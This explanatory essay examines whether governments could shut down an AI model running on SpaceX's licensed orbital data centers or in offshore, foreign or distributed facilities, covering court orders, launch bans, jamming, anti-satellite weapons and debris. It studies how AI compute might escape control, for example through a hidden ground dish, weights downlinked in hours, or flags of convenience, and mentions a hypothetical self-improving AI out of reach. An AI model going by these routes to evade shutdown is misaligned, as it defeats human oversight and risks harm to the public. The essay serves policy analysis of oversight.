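In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio transmissions, to approve up to one million data center satellites. When the FCC (2026) invited public comment in February, it quoted SpaceX's description of the system as a first step toward a civilization "that can harness the Sun's full power". The agency's Space Bureau granted the application for the system, which SpaceX calls Starmind, on November 25 in order DA 26-1273. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that at least nine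 companies, five of them American, plan orbital data centers, but that the FCC has approved only SpaceX's application so far.

The license covers six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 km, but the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only in the two bands below 600 km, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). Before SpaceX can use the other four, it must apply to modify the license and submit a final plan. Canales (2026) points out in *Starmind* that SpaceX's own layout puts nearly all the satellites above 600 km, so the FCC will have to make another decision before most of the system can launch.

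That decision is partly about how to dispose of dead satellites. The FCC normally requires those in this region to reenter the atmosphere within five years. SpaceX wants the option of moving some into other Earth orbits or into orbit around the Sun, and the bureau put off ruling on that.

SpaceX also has to meet deadlines to keep the license. The last column gives the average pace needed to just meet each deadline, not counting replacements for failed satellites.

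| Deadline | Satellites working in their assigned orbits | Average pace since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | about 137 a day |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | about 365 a day |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | about 684 a day |

SpaceX has a little over 11,000 satellites in orbit now, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*. It could start well before 2033, but the later deadlines would still be extraordinarily hard to meet. Missing them would cost it little up front, because the FCC didn't require a bond, which is money an operator can lose if it doesn't build what it promised. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. (Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to reject the application.)

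The radio permission is modest, because the satellites would normally communicate by laser through Starlink. *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) describes the radio links as a backup for that network and for tracking and commanding the satellites in an emergency. SpaceX must avoid interfering with other authorized users of these frequencies and must accept interference from them. It must also report twice a year on how many satellites it has deployed, how many have come down and how often it acted to avoid a close approach.

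None of the conditions in these published accounts concerns AI models, customers' data or a way to shut the computers down. The accounts don't list every condition, so one could exist, but it would be odd for a radio regulator to add it. The closest existing rule, in the international Radio Regulations, requires satellites to have a device that lets an operator stop their radio emissions immediately by remote command. An operator could comply with that rule and still leave the chips running and the lasers transmitting.

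### Nobody's job

Smith reports that the FCC treated effects on the environment and on astronomy as outside its jurisdiction, and Canales adds that it declined to judge whether orbital data centers make commercial sense. The American Astronomical Society replied that the FCC should consider astronomy "in the absence of another licensing agency" that could do so.

AI falls into a similar gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to let a payload launch if it would endanger public safety or national security, but it does not review whatever the FCC or the Commerce Department already regulates. Commerce licenses satellites that photograph Earth. No agency is specifically responsible for asking what a computer in orbit will be used for or who could switch it off. SpaceX cited surging demand for AI computing in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments*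 (2026), so the FCC knew the satellites were meant for AI, but it was licensing their radio links.

The Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce has proposed a "mission authorization" process for new kinds of space operations. In July a House committee held a hearing on the plan, which would speed up approvals (Gardner 2026, *Washington Updates*). Officials could use such a process to ask about the AI on board. For now, the supervision that Article VI requires seems to cover where Starmind's satellites are and how they will come down, but not what they compute.

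### An order from an American court

Suppose a federal judge in Texas found that an AI model running on Starmind was breaking into hospital computers, and ordered SpaceX to stop it. The hospitals' lawyers would deliver the order to SpaceX's offices in Texas. The order would bind the company, its executives and the engineers who run the satellites. An engineer would send a command through a ground station to a Starlink satellite, which would pass it by laser to the satellites running the model. If the laser link failed, the engineer could send the command by the backup radio.

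The judge wouldn't need any power in space, because everyone receiving the order would be in Texas. SpaceX might argue that the law it had broken didn't apply in orbit, since American courts presume that Congress legislates only for the United States unless it indicates otherwise. That argument has some basis, because Congress passed a special law in 1990 to make patents apply aboard American-controlled spacecraft. But it would be weak here, because the hospitals and the people operating the satellites would all be on American soil.

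If SpaceX refused, the judge could fine the company, have marshals seize its property or jail its executives, just as in a case about Memphis. The FCC could also revoke the Starmind license, but this might backfire. SpaceX would lose the legal right to use the backup command link, which runs on radio, but could keep using the main one, which runs on lasers that the FCC doesn't license. To cut off the satellites' traffic, the FCC would probably also have to act against Starlink's radio links to the ground. Millions of people depend on those links for internet access, so this would harm bystanders much more than switching off the power to one building.

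American legal authority is strong as long as someone at SpaceX is willing and able to send the shutdown command. If nobody is, the government needs a way to cut off the satellites' supplies or disable them, which a court ruling cannot provide.

The U.S. government can influence American satellite companies without going to court. During the 2026 war with Iran, it asked commercial imaging companies to withhold pictures of the region. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company that photographs most of Earth's land every day, stopped releasing them. The company controlled who received the images, so officials didn't need access to the satellites. The request was hard to ignore because Planet Labs also needed a Commerce Department license, which lets officials restrict imaging for national security reasons.

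The episode is good evidence that satellite companies respond to pressure from the government that licenses them, but weaker evidence about Starmind. Planet Labs cooperated, as Anthropic did over Fable. Officials also wanted Planet Labs to withhold a product from customers, which is easier to verify than a model shutdown. No known condition in the Starmind license gives officials an equivalent power over AI.

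### An order from a German court

If the hospitals were in Germany, a court in Berlin could claim jurisdiction to give the order because the harm happened there. It could fine SpaceX up to €250,000 for each violation, and European regulators could add much larger fines under other laws. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can also require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, but the model could go on running in orbit.

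The hospitals would need an American court's help to make SpaceX stop the model. No treaty obliges American courts to enforce German judgments. Texas's law on enforcing foreign judgments covers only judgments for money and excludes fines. A Texas judge could still enforce the German order out of respect for the German court, but might well refuse if the order conflicted with American law. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove certain search results worldwide. A few months later, a federal judge in California blocked the order's enforcement in the United States.

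The German hospitals might do better to sue SpaceX in Texas from the start. Foreigners can bring cases in American courts, and a Texas judge could give the order that the Berlin court couldn't enforce. But this would still leave the decision to an American judge.

Germany's own leverage comes from what SpaceX has or wants in Europe. A satellite company needs a country's permission, often called landing rights, to serve customers there. German regulators could withdraw permission for Starlink's ground stations and customers' dishes, and courts could take action against Starlink's European subsidiary and its bank accounts. Brazil won its dispute with X this way, but such pressure would work less well against a model that had no European customers and did research only for its owner.

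Iran had even less to bargain with. It complained to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, that people were using Starlink inside the country without its permission. The agency's Radio Regulations Board sided with Iran and in 2024 called on the United States and Norway, which had both filed for frequencies Starlink used, to have the terminals disabled. Iranians were still using Starlink in 2025. Iran's government blocks much of the internet, so many people will be glad of that, but a country with a better cause would also depend on the US government to enforce such a decision.

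Germany could complain to the United States under Article VI, and American officials could reply that they were supervising SpaceX adequately. If patients had died, Germany could also claim compensation under the Liability Convention of 1972, which makes launching states pay for deaths, injuries and property damage that their space objects cause on the ground. It would have to argue that the satellite, and not just the software it was running, had caused the deaths. Even if Germany won, the convention would not require a shutdown.

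The United States would have the same difficulty with a Chinese orbital data center. American officials could keep its services out of the American market, impose sanctions on its owner and protest to Beijing, but they would have no legal right to switch it off.

Putting an AI system in orbit therefore makes other countries depend more on the state of registry. If an American president relied on the founder's AI and chose not to act, an American court might still intervene, but no other country's courts or police could lawfully take over the satellites.

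### Launching under another flag

Shipowners often choose which country's rules apply to their ships by choosing where to register them. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity, although few of the owners live there. A founder who disliked American supervision might look for a country with similarly relaxed rules to register satellites.

Some countries already file for radio frequencies with the ITU on behalf of foreign satellite projects. Around 1990 the Pacific kingdom of Tonga claimed 16 orbital positions for communications satellites, far more than it could use, and later rented out some of those it obtained. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites that E-Space, a company founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler, planned to build. These filings reserve frequencies but don't determine which country has jurisdiction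 over a satellite.

A company has a harder time choosing where its satellite is registered, because only a launching state can register it. If SpaceX launches from Texas or Florida, the United States is permanently a launching state. Another country could also qualify if it procured the launch, but SpaceX couldn't choose that country's register unless both governments agreed.

Launching from abroad wouldn't easily get around this. An American company needs an FAA license to launch from anywhere in the world. A foreign subsidiary launching from foreign soil might not need one, but it would need rockets, and SpaceX can't send its rockets or their designs abroad without an export license. The most advanced AI chips are under export controls too.

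A founder could instead try to change a satellite's registration once it was in orbit. States have done this by agreement. After the 1997 handover of Hong Kong, for example, Britain transferred several Hong Kong satellites to China's register. But for many kinds of satellite, US export rules treat transferring registration or control to a foreigner as an export, even though nothing is shipped, so the founder would again need the US government's permission.

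In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a California startup that SpaceX bought in 2021, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket without permission from the FCC, which had rejected its application because the satellites might be too small to track. The FCC found out, and Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and accept closer oversight. The FCC hadn't been able to prevent the launch, and a rich founder could easily afford such a penalty. But Swarm settled partly because it needed licenses for the rest of its satellites, and an operator that has to keep replacing worn-out chips would also need permission for each new launch.

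To escape American authority more completely, a founder would have to move the company, its key staff and its rocket factories abroad before the US government objected. This would be especially hard for Musk, because SpaceX builds and launches its rockets in the United States and sells services to the Pentagon. The new host country would then have a duty to supervise the satellites. It might supervise them badly if it depended on the founder's money, but most governments would find it easier to pressure a small host country than the United States.

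## Whether an orbital data center could be stopped by force or starved of supplies

Suppose an American court orders a company to shut down an AI model on its satellites, but the founder refuses, and the engineers who could send the shutdown command side with the founder or have lost their jobs to AI. Officials would then have to act against the satellites or whatever keeps them running.

### Between a court order and a missile

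Leicht, writing in August 2026, thinks officials could then only keep issuing orders or shoot the satellites down. He expects this to cause two opposite mistakes. Officials might do too little about a dangerous system, such as an AI improving itself on satellites nobody could reach, or they might destroy valuable equipment because of an AI that was only mildly worrying.

Some people argue that only a military strike could stop an orbital data center. Others reply that a government can still fine the company, impose sanctions on it or arrest its executives. Those penalties would work only if someone who can switch off the satellites still fears prison or financial ruin.

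Even then, officials would have more options than Leicht lists, because a satellite company directs its fleet from buildings on Earth. Police could take over the control center and, if they found the cryptographic keys and one cooperative engineer, send the shutdown command themselves. A founder who expected a raid could keep the keys somewhere else, and government hackers might then try to break in.

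In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), the research group Forethought calls ground equipment the weak link in the security of orbital data centers. It cites the 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat, in which hackers disabled thousands of modems across Europe by breaking into its ground systems. They didn't take control of the satellite, so the attack is only a partial precedent. Hacking might stop a fleet within hours or fail completely, and officials couldn't be sure of the outcome beforehand.

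### How soon this could matter

So far, companies have run AI in orbit only on a tiny scale. The startup Starcloud launched a 60 kg satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in 2025, and a Chinese project with 12 satellites has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

The main attraction of orbit is sunlight. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a solar panel produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth. The main obstacle is the cost of launch, which Forethought put at about $1,500 per kilogram in early 2026. It estimated what one gigawatt of computing, about the size of today's largest data centers, would cost over five years:

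| Location and power source | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, electricity grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar panels with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, own solar panels and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

Orbital data centers become competitive at a launch price of about $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of the early 2026 price. The two cheapest orbital estimates also assume lighter equipment. Computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in every row of the table, so cheaper launches could reduce only the rest of the total.

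To reach $100 per kilogram, SpaceX would have to reuse both parts of its Starship rocket, the booster and the upper stage, called Ship. Forethought assumes that building both costs $90 million. If each flew ten times, the construction cost would be $9 million per flight. Adding $5 million for operations and dividing by a payload of 150 tonnes gives about $93 per kilogram. Boosters of SpaceX's older Falcon rocket typically fly about 15 times, so ten flights is a reasonable target for the Starship booster. Ship is harder to reuse because it returns from orbit much faster and hotter.

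Starship has come closer to this since Forethought published its estimates in May. On September 28 it reached orbit for the first time and released 26 Starlink satellites, although an engine on the upper stage shut down early, according to SpaceX's account in David (2026), *SpaceX Report*. On November 14 the launch tower caught a returning Ship for the first time (Xinhua, 2026, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test*). The booster from that flight came down in the sea after a low-fuel alarm. *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026) notes that SpaceX had reflown boosters only twice and hadn't yet shown that it could relaunch either stage quickly.

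Musk wants 10,000 launches a year by 2030. US regulators currently allow about 145, which Forethought estimates could carry roughly half a gigawatt of computing. According to Canales, SpaceX told investors that its goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year would take thousands of launches a year. At Leicht's figure of about 250 launches per gigawatt, that goal would take 25,000 launches a year.

Skeptics question the cost as well as the schedule. Canales reviewed four independent models that put the cost of orbital computing at about one and a half to more than three times that of computing on the ground. Policy Gradients' *A Wardenclyffe in Space* also puts it at about three times the ground cost unless launch prices fall tenfold. SpaceX itself has warned investors that its orbital computing may never become commercially viable, according to a Reuters report described in Satellite Today (2026).

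Radiation can also corrupt data and gradually ruin chips. Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won’t Be In Space Anytime Soon* argues that operators would need three copies of every system to catch the errors, which would at least triple launch costs. Forethought is more optimistic, because a Google chip survived about 20 times the radiation that a shielded chip would receive in five years in orbit. Breakthrough Journal objects that Google tested the chip with protons at only one energy, while satellites encounter many kinds of radiation.

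The case for triple copies is strongest for training, in which thousands of chips work in step for months and one fault can disrupt them all. It is weaker for inference, because a fault affects only one request, which the operator can run again. Forethought expects early orbital data centers to do mainly inference. Today's laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, far too little for training a frontier model. A founder could therefore keep an existing model running in orbit but would probably have to train its successor on the ground, where officials could reach it.

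Forethought doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030, unless AI transforms the economy first. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts of compute during 2031. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030, but SpaceX would have to reuse rockets quickly and routinely in 2027 and launch more than 10,000 times in 2028. After November's flight, the slow scenario still looks much closer to what SpaceX can do.

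A founder who wanted only to keep one model out of reach would need far less computing capacity. At 250 launches per gigawatt, each launch carries about 4 megawatts of computing, so ten launches would carry 40. That is much less than the hundreds of megawatts of gas generation xAI has reportedly installed in Memphis, but it could run many copies of a model. The founder might also be willing to pay three times the ground price, and a pilot fleet that failed commercially could still be hard to shut down.

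### Cutting off what the satellites need

The Federal Aviation Administration could ground a company's rockets in a day, and police could stop trucks from entering the launch site. Leicht expects launch sites to become the main place where governments have power over AI companies. He notes that the mayor of Starbase, the Texas town around SpaceX's launch site, is a SpaceX executive, but a federal launch ban wouldn't need the mayor's consent. The ban would affect the company only over several years, as its satellites wore out.

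**Replacement chips.** To replace a dead chip in orbit, the company has to launch another satellite, whereas a technician on the ground can swap in a spare. An embargo on chips would therefore work as slowly as a launch ban, or more slowly if the company had a stockpile. SpaceX makes roughly 85% of its components itself but still has more than 3,000 suppliers, according to Policy Gradients. Foreign governments might have some influence over the supply, because Asian factories make most of the optical parts that link AI chips.

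Closing the ground stations would disrupt the service within minutes. But after September's launch, SpaceX contacted every new satellite by laser, through ground stations and through customers' dishes, so officials would have to block several routes. Leicht doubts that ground stations would give a government lasting power, because the owner could switch to a backup site.

A founder who didn't need customers might need only one hidden dish to stay in contact with the data center. If the AI's weights filled one terabyte, a satellite could send them to a dish at 200 megabits per second in about 11 hours. Research results would take much less time. Cutting every link would isolate the AI without stopping it, and would also prevent officials from sending it a shutdown command.

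**Radio spectrum.** Canceling the data center's radio license would take legal effect immediately, but a founder who ignored a court would probably keep transmitting. The government could then jam the signals by drowning them out with radio noise. Russia tried this against Starlink in Ukraine in 2022, and SpaceX largely defeated it with software updates. In 2026, Iranian jamming blocked more than 80% of Starlink's data packets. SpaceX cut the loss to around 10% in some areas but never fully restored the service. Jamming therefore works quickly but unreliably, mostly near the jammer, and doesn't affect the laser links between satellites.

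**Operators.** Starlink satellites already steer around debris automatically, more than 300,000 times a year across the fleet. If every engineer stopped work, a similar fleet might keep running for weeks or months, until it developed faults that its software couldn't fix. Engineers could have more effect by helping the government, because one who knew the system and had the right keys could shut it down in minutes.

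A data center on the ground shuts down if its owner stops paying for electricity. Satellites get free sunlight, and Forethought estimates that they cost almost nothing to run, apart from replacements. Those would cost about $7 billion a year for each gigawatt, based on its middle estimate of $35 billion every five years. Freezing the company's money would therefore stop it from replacing satellites, but it could keep using the ones already in orbit. However, a company with large debts might go bankrupt within months. A bankruptcy judge can replace the management with a trustee even if the founder has most of the votes, though the trustee would still need the keys to control the satellites.

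### How fast a fleet would wear out

Because nobody can repair the satellites, Forethought assumes that a fleet loses 9% of its remaining computing power each year. It expects a satellite to stay in service for five years, after which about 62% of the fleet's original computing power would be left.

That assumption is based on Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If each interruption had destroyed one chip, the annual loss would have been about 17%. This is a useful pessimistic case because many of the interruptions weren't permanent chip failures.

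These percentages are for a fleet in which every satellite is new when launches stop. If the company had launched satellites evenly over the previous five years, the oldest would already be due for retirement and the fleet would shrink much faster, as the last column shows.

| Years after the last launch | All new, 9% yearly loss | All new, 17% yearly loss | Mixed ages, 9% yearly loss, retired after five years |
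|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 83% | 76% |
| 2 | 83% | 69% | 54% |
| 3 | 75% | 57% | 34% |
| 4 | 69% | 47% | 16% |
| 5 | 62% | 39% | 0% |

Even the fastest of these declines would be too slow to stop an AI that was breaking into hospital computers. A launch ban would be more useful against a founder who was gradually building political power, since losing nearly half the fleet in two years could disrupt a long-term plan.

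The failure rate in orbit is unknown. Radiation could raise it, while the absence of dust and humidity could lower it. The founder might keep satellites running past five years. Forethought chose the five-year figure partly because new chips would by then be several times more efficient. That matters less to someone who can't launch replacements than to a business with competitors.

Better software could make up for some of the failed chips. If researchers found a way to run the same model with half the computation, a fleet with 62% of its chips still working could do more work than it did when new. The founder could send up these improvements as long as one link to the ground worked.

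### One satellite and thousands

If waiting would take too long, a government might consider an anti-satellite weapon, which can disable or destroy a satellite. The best-tested kind is a missile launched from the ground or a ship to collide with its target. In 2008 a US Navy ship used one to destroy a failing American spy satellite about 250 km up. China, Russia and India have also destroyed their own satellites.

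SpaceX's planned data center satellites would be easy to find. They would be 70 to 75 meters across (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*) and would follow predictable paths. Nobody could hide them or put them in a bunker, so Leicht thinks attackers have the advantage in space. The satellites would also have no people on board, so destroying one would kill nobody, whereas bombing a data center on the ground might kill people.

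Forethought thinks the defender has the advantage if the target is a whole constellation, because an attacker has to deal with the satellites one at a time while the owner can launch replacements in batches. The two views are compatible, since a government might be able to destroy any satellite it chose but not all of them.

At 250 launches per gigawatt and about 30 satellites per launch, a one-gigawatt fleet would have about 7,500 satellites. Forethought's middle estimate for the fleet is $35 billion, or about $4.7 million per satellite. Forethought says anti-satellite missiles cost tens of millions of dollars each. At $20 million per missile, and with no misses, the government would spend $150 billion to destroy the fleet. No country is known to have thousands of such missiles. Destroying a pilot fleet of 300 satellites would cost $6 billion at the same price, which is expensive but conceivable.

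Destroying half the fleet wouldn't necessarily stop the model, because a single satellite might be able to run a copy. Each would have about 130 kilowatts of computing, roughly one modern rack of AI chips. The government would have to destroy nearly all the satellites that held the model's weights, or cut off any that remained.

The owner's advantage also depends on being able to launch replacements. The US government could close an American company's launch pads first, and the company then couldn't replace any satellites the government destroyed. A foreign government couldn't close the pads without attacking American soil. Even firing at the satellites could start a war, since they would be American property under American jurisdiction.

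Some weapons would do less damage. In 2022 a Chinese spacecraft, Shijian-21, docked with a dead navigation satellite and towed it into a disposal orbit. A similar craft might cut a data center satellite's power by turning its solar panels away from the Sun. According to Forethought, the United States, Russia and China are all developing spacecraft that can approach satellites to inspect or disable them, and US military intelligence believes that China is working on microwave weapons that could ruin a satellite's electronics without breaking it up.

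These weapons weaken Leicht's claim that officials could choose only between court orders and destruction. The weapons could disable a few satellites as a warning, or perhaps stop a small pilot fleet. But a spacecraft needs time and fuel to move from one target to the next, and no country has shown that it could disable thousands of satellites this way.

A nuclear explosion could disable many satellites at once, an option Forethought calls "the orbital equivalent of salting the earth". After the United States set off a bomb about 400 km above the Pacific in 1962, the radiation damaged several satellites, including some belonging to other countries.

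### Debris

A missile breaks a satellite into fragments that keep orbiting at more than 7 km per second. At that speed, a piece the size of a marble can wreck another satellite. When China destroyed one of its old weather satellites in 2007, it created more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in 2021, creating more than 1,500 such pieces, and the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter in their docked spacecraft.

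Debris stays dangerous for longer at higher altitudes. Thin air drags most fragments down from 500 km within several years, but fragments at 1,000 km can take centuries to fall. Nearly all of SpaceX's planned data center satellites would be above 600 km.

Nobody could shoot down a large constellation and expect to go on using the same orbits, because of the debris. If each of 7,500 satellites broke into 1,500 trackable pieces, there would be about 11 million pieces, compared with the roughly 40,000 objects of all kinds that space agencies tracked in 2025. The comparison is crude, since satellites break up differently. Fragments could also hit other satellites and create more fragments, in a chain reaction known as Kessler syndrome. Weather forecasters, armies, astronauts and Starlink customers would all suffer, including in countries with no part in the dispute.

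The United States promised in 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The promise doesn't rule out using them in an attack, but the debris could hit other satellites, and the United States has more of those than any other country. A founder could reasonably doubt that an American president would ruin orbits that the US military depends on just to stop one company's AI.

Leicht thinks the fear of debris could also restrain the owners of orbital data centers. If several countries had many anti-satellite weapons, they could threaten "mutually-assured Kessler syndrome" against anyone who used AI in orbit recklessly. The threat would be most believable from a country with few satellites, and the company with the most satellites would lose the most. Leicht admits that such weapons are imprecise and likely to escalate a conflict, but sees no other way for countries to restrain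 one another if powerful AI moves into orbit.

That threat could influence a company before it launched anything. Leicht expects that widespread anti-satellite weapons would make satellites much harder to insure, and might ruin the prospects for computing in space. Even if a founder doubted that anyone would shoot, the company would still have to persuade its insurers.

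## Foreign hosts, ships, special zones and copies spread across many machines

A founder could also try to escape American officials by running the model in another country, on a ship, in a zone with its own laws or on thousands of strangers' computers. This would probably cost less than running it in orbit, but the founder would depend on the people who have power over each of these places.

### A country that would host the machines

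Suppose a founder moved a data center to a country whose government had promised to ignore American court orders. US marshals couldn't enter the building, and a Texas judge's shutdown order would have little force unless a local court chose to enforce it. But the host government's police could enter at any time, and its electricity company could cut the power. The government could also demand more over time, and a founder who couldn't safely go home would find it hard to refuse. It might start with taxes and later want a share of the company, or the use of the AI for its army.

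The founder would be hard to arrest in some countries. The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, but not with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, China or Russia. These treaties usually cover only acts that are serious crimes in both countries, and ignoring an order to switch off an AI might not be a serious crime in the host country.

Extradition can also take far longer than seizing machines. In January 2012, US prosecutors took the file-sharing site Megaupload offline by seizing its web addresses and searching its servers in Virginia. New Zealand police arrested its founder, Kim Dotcom, the next day, but the country's justice minister didn't sign the order to extradite him until August 2024, and Dotcom went on fighting it. If his servers had been in a country that protected him, the site might have stayed online.

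A founder who stayed abroad could still lose property at home. In the 1920s the oil executive Harry Blackmer stayed in France to avoid testifying about the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. An American court fined him $60,000 for contempt, to be paid from his American property, and the Supreme Court upheld the fines in 1932. Musk has far more to lose, since a court could seize his SpaceX shares. His Class B shares would normally lose their extra votes if the court sold them to strangers.

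The data center would also need chips, and exporting the most advanced ones to many countries requires an American license. In May 2025 Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 chips to a Saudi state-owned company, the first stage of a plan to supply several hundred thousand over five years, according to Computer Weekly. The US government can attach conditions to such licenses or refuse the next one. A refusal would work even more slowly than a launch ban against satellites, because technicians could repair the machines already in the data center.

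Leicht doubts that moving abroad would free AI companies from politics. In allied countries they might face the same opposition to data centers as at home, and in autocracies they would be exposed to export controls and regional unrest.

### Data embassies

A few governments have formally agreed to set up data embassies, which Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes as data centers located in one country but under the jurisdiction and control of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first one in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in Luxembourg so that its government could keep functioning after an invasion or a cyberattack. Luxembourg's police can't enter the Estonian premises without permission.

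This protects a friendly government's records but not a private company's AI. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published on April 14, 2025, would go much further. Private data centers could host a foreign entity's data, software and services under a foreign country's laws, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). In a Private Hub, one of three types in the draft, a foreign government, called the guest country, would be the only operator, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). In the other two, companies would run the data centers, but a foreign country's law would cover the data.

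Even if Saudi Arabia passed this law, it would be of limited use to a founder trying to escape American law. If the United States were the guest country, the law would extend American authority onto Saudi soil. The founder would need another guest country willing to leave the AI alone, Saudi Arabia would have to accept that country as a partner, and either government could later change its mind.

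The law was apparently still a draft in mid-2026. The consultation closed in May 2025, and Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation with AI Hub*, a blog post by a data center contractor, predicted that the final text would come in early 2026. In June 2026, Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) described the draft as still under review. The summary of DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), from July, lists many new Saudi AI policies but not this law.

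### Ships and platforms

Several companies want to put data centers on water, for ordinary reasons such as scarce land and easy cooling. In 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics, part of a Turkish group that operates floating power stations, agreed to work on converting a ship into a data center by 2027. OpenAI and two Samsung companies agreed to explore floating data centers. The American startup Panthalassa is developing floats that would make electricity from waves far out at sea and use it to run AI chips on board.

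A data center moored in a port gives its owner no legal advantage, because a country's ordinary law applies up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from its coast. Out to 200 nautical miles (370 km), only the coastal state can authorize and regulate platforms built for economic purposes. A founder can't avoid these rules by declaring a platform a country, because under the law of the sea an artificial island has no territorial waters of its own.

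On the high seas, a ship is normally under the jurisdiction of the country where it is registered. That country can board the ship itself or allow another country's navy to do so. A founder could register the ship in a small country that supervised it lightly, but the United States could press that country to allow a boarding. A ship without a genuine flag has less protection. In December 2025, US forces seized the oil tanker Skipper off Venezuela under a warrant from an American judge, and Guyana said the tanker had been falsely flying the Guyanese flag.

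Governments can also act against a ship's suppliers. In 1967 Britain made it a crime for British people to supply the pirate radio ships off its coast or advertise on them, and most of the stations soon closed. A ship full of AI chips would need fuel or its own source of power, spare parts, insurance and a satellite link. The founder would give up cheap grid electricity and fast cables to shore, and would have to protect the computers from salt water and storms.

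### HavenCo on Sealand

The best historical test of an offshore data center is HavenCo, which in 2000 began renting out computers on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform off the English coast. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) recounts its history. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform and in 1967 declared it an independent principality. After his son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a passing ship, an English court ruled in 1968 that it had no jurisdiction over offenses on the platform.

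British officials planned how they might land on the platform from a frigate or helicopters. But they decided that Bates was doing no actual harm and nothing justified using force or passing a special law. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters from 3 to 12 nautical miles, which took in Sealand, but it still left the family alone.

HavenCo's founders promised customers a place where courts couldn't demand their data. The founders hoped for up to $65 million in revenue by the end of the third year, but the company attracted only about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. It lost its cable connection for two months when the provider went bankrupt, and the backup satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection of the time.

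The Bates family, not Britain, eventually took over HavenCo. In 2002 an entrepreneur wanted to stream films from Sealand without the studios' permission. The family refused, partly because they feared the United States would pressure Britain. That November they took control of the company's servers, and co-founder Ryan Lackey later complained that they had effectively nationalized the company. Michael Bates disputes his account. In its business plan, HavenCo had judged the family unlikely to break the contract, because the company would control the platform once it had moved in.

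Grimmelmann argues in *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that HavenCo failed because there was too little law. Its founders rejected other countries' laws but relied on Sealand's law to protect them from Sealand's rulers, and Sealand had no independent court that could make the ruling family keep its promises.

A rich founder could buy better cables than HavenCo had, and perhaps the Sealand platform as well, but that wouldn't make British officials as patient as they were with Bates. They would have a much better reason to send helicopters if they believed that an AI on Sealand was breaking into hospital computers.

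### Próspera and Starbase

A founder might prefer a special zone on land, with reliable power and laws that suit the company. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known recent attempt. Under a 2013 Honduran law, an American company set up a zone there with its own taxes, business rules and arbitration service, though Honduras's constitution and criminal law still applied.

In 2022 Honduras's Congress repealed the law that allowed special zones such as Próspera. The company behind Próspera argued that Honduras had guaranteed its legal position for 50 years, and it filed a claim for nearly $11 billion with the World Bank's arbitration center. In 2024 the country's Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional. Próspera stayed open, and in 2025 the arbitrators rejected an early attempt by Honduras to have the claim dismissed.

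The threat of owing $11 billion could make a small country hesitate to close a zone. But arbitrators can't keep the police out, so a government that considered an AI dangerous could shut down the data center immediately and argue about compensation for years afterward. The founder would also depend on the company running the zone, much as HavenCo depended on the Bates family.

In May 2025, residents of Starbase, SpaceX's company town in Texas, voted 212 to 6 to make it a city. Most residents had ties to SpaceX. According to Leicht, the town covers 1.5 square miles and has about 500 residents and more than 4,000 SpaceX workers. Leicht thinks it is becoming as sovereign as a place inside the United States can be.

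Legally, Starbase is a city like many others in Texas. It can make zoning rules, collect taxes and set up a police force and a court for minor offenses. State troopers and federal agents don't need its permission to enter, and the Texas legislature can change its powers. SpaceX benefits from not having to deal with an independent local government. Most towns can bargain with the owner of a data center or delay its building permits, but in Starbase the company would largely be bargaining with itself. State and federal officials could still have the electricity cut off.

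### Many data centers, one owner

A founder could spread the AI over many places instead of looking for one safe place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a workshop paper, distinguishes two ways to do this: a large company can spread a training run over its own data centers, or a community can train a model over the internet with nobody in central control.

A company that spreads a model across many sites keeps exclusive control of it if the company owns them all. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. A government could close every site in its own territory on the same day. But if the sites were in four countries, all four governments would have to act, and one unwilling government could leave a copy running. Each additional country would also give another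 government the chance to seize the weights.

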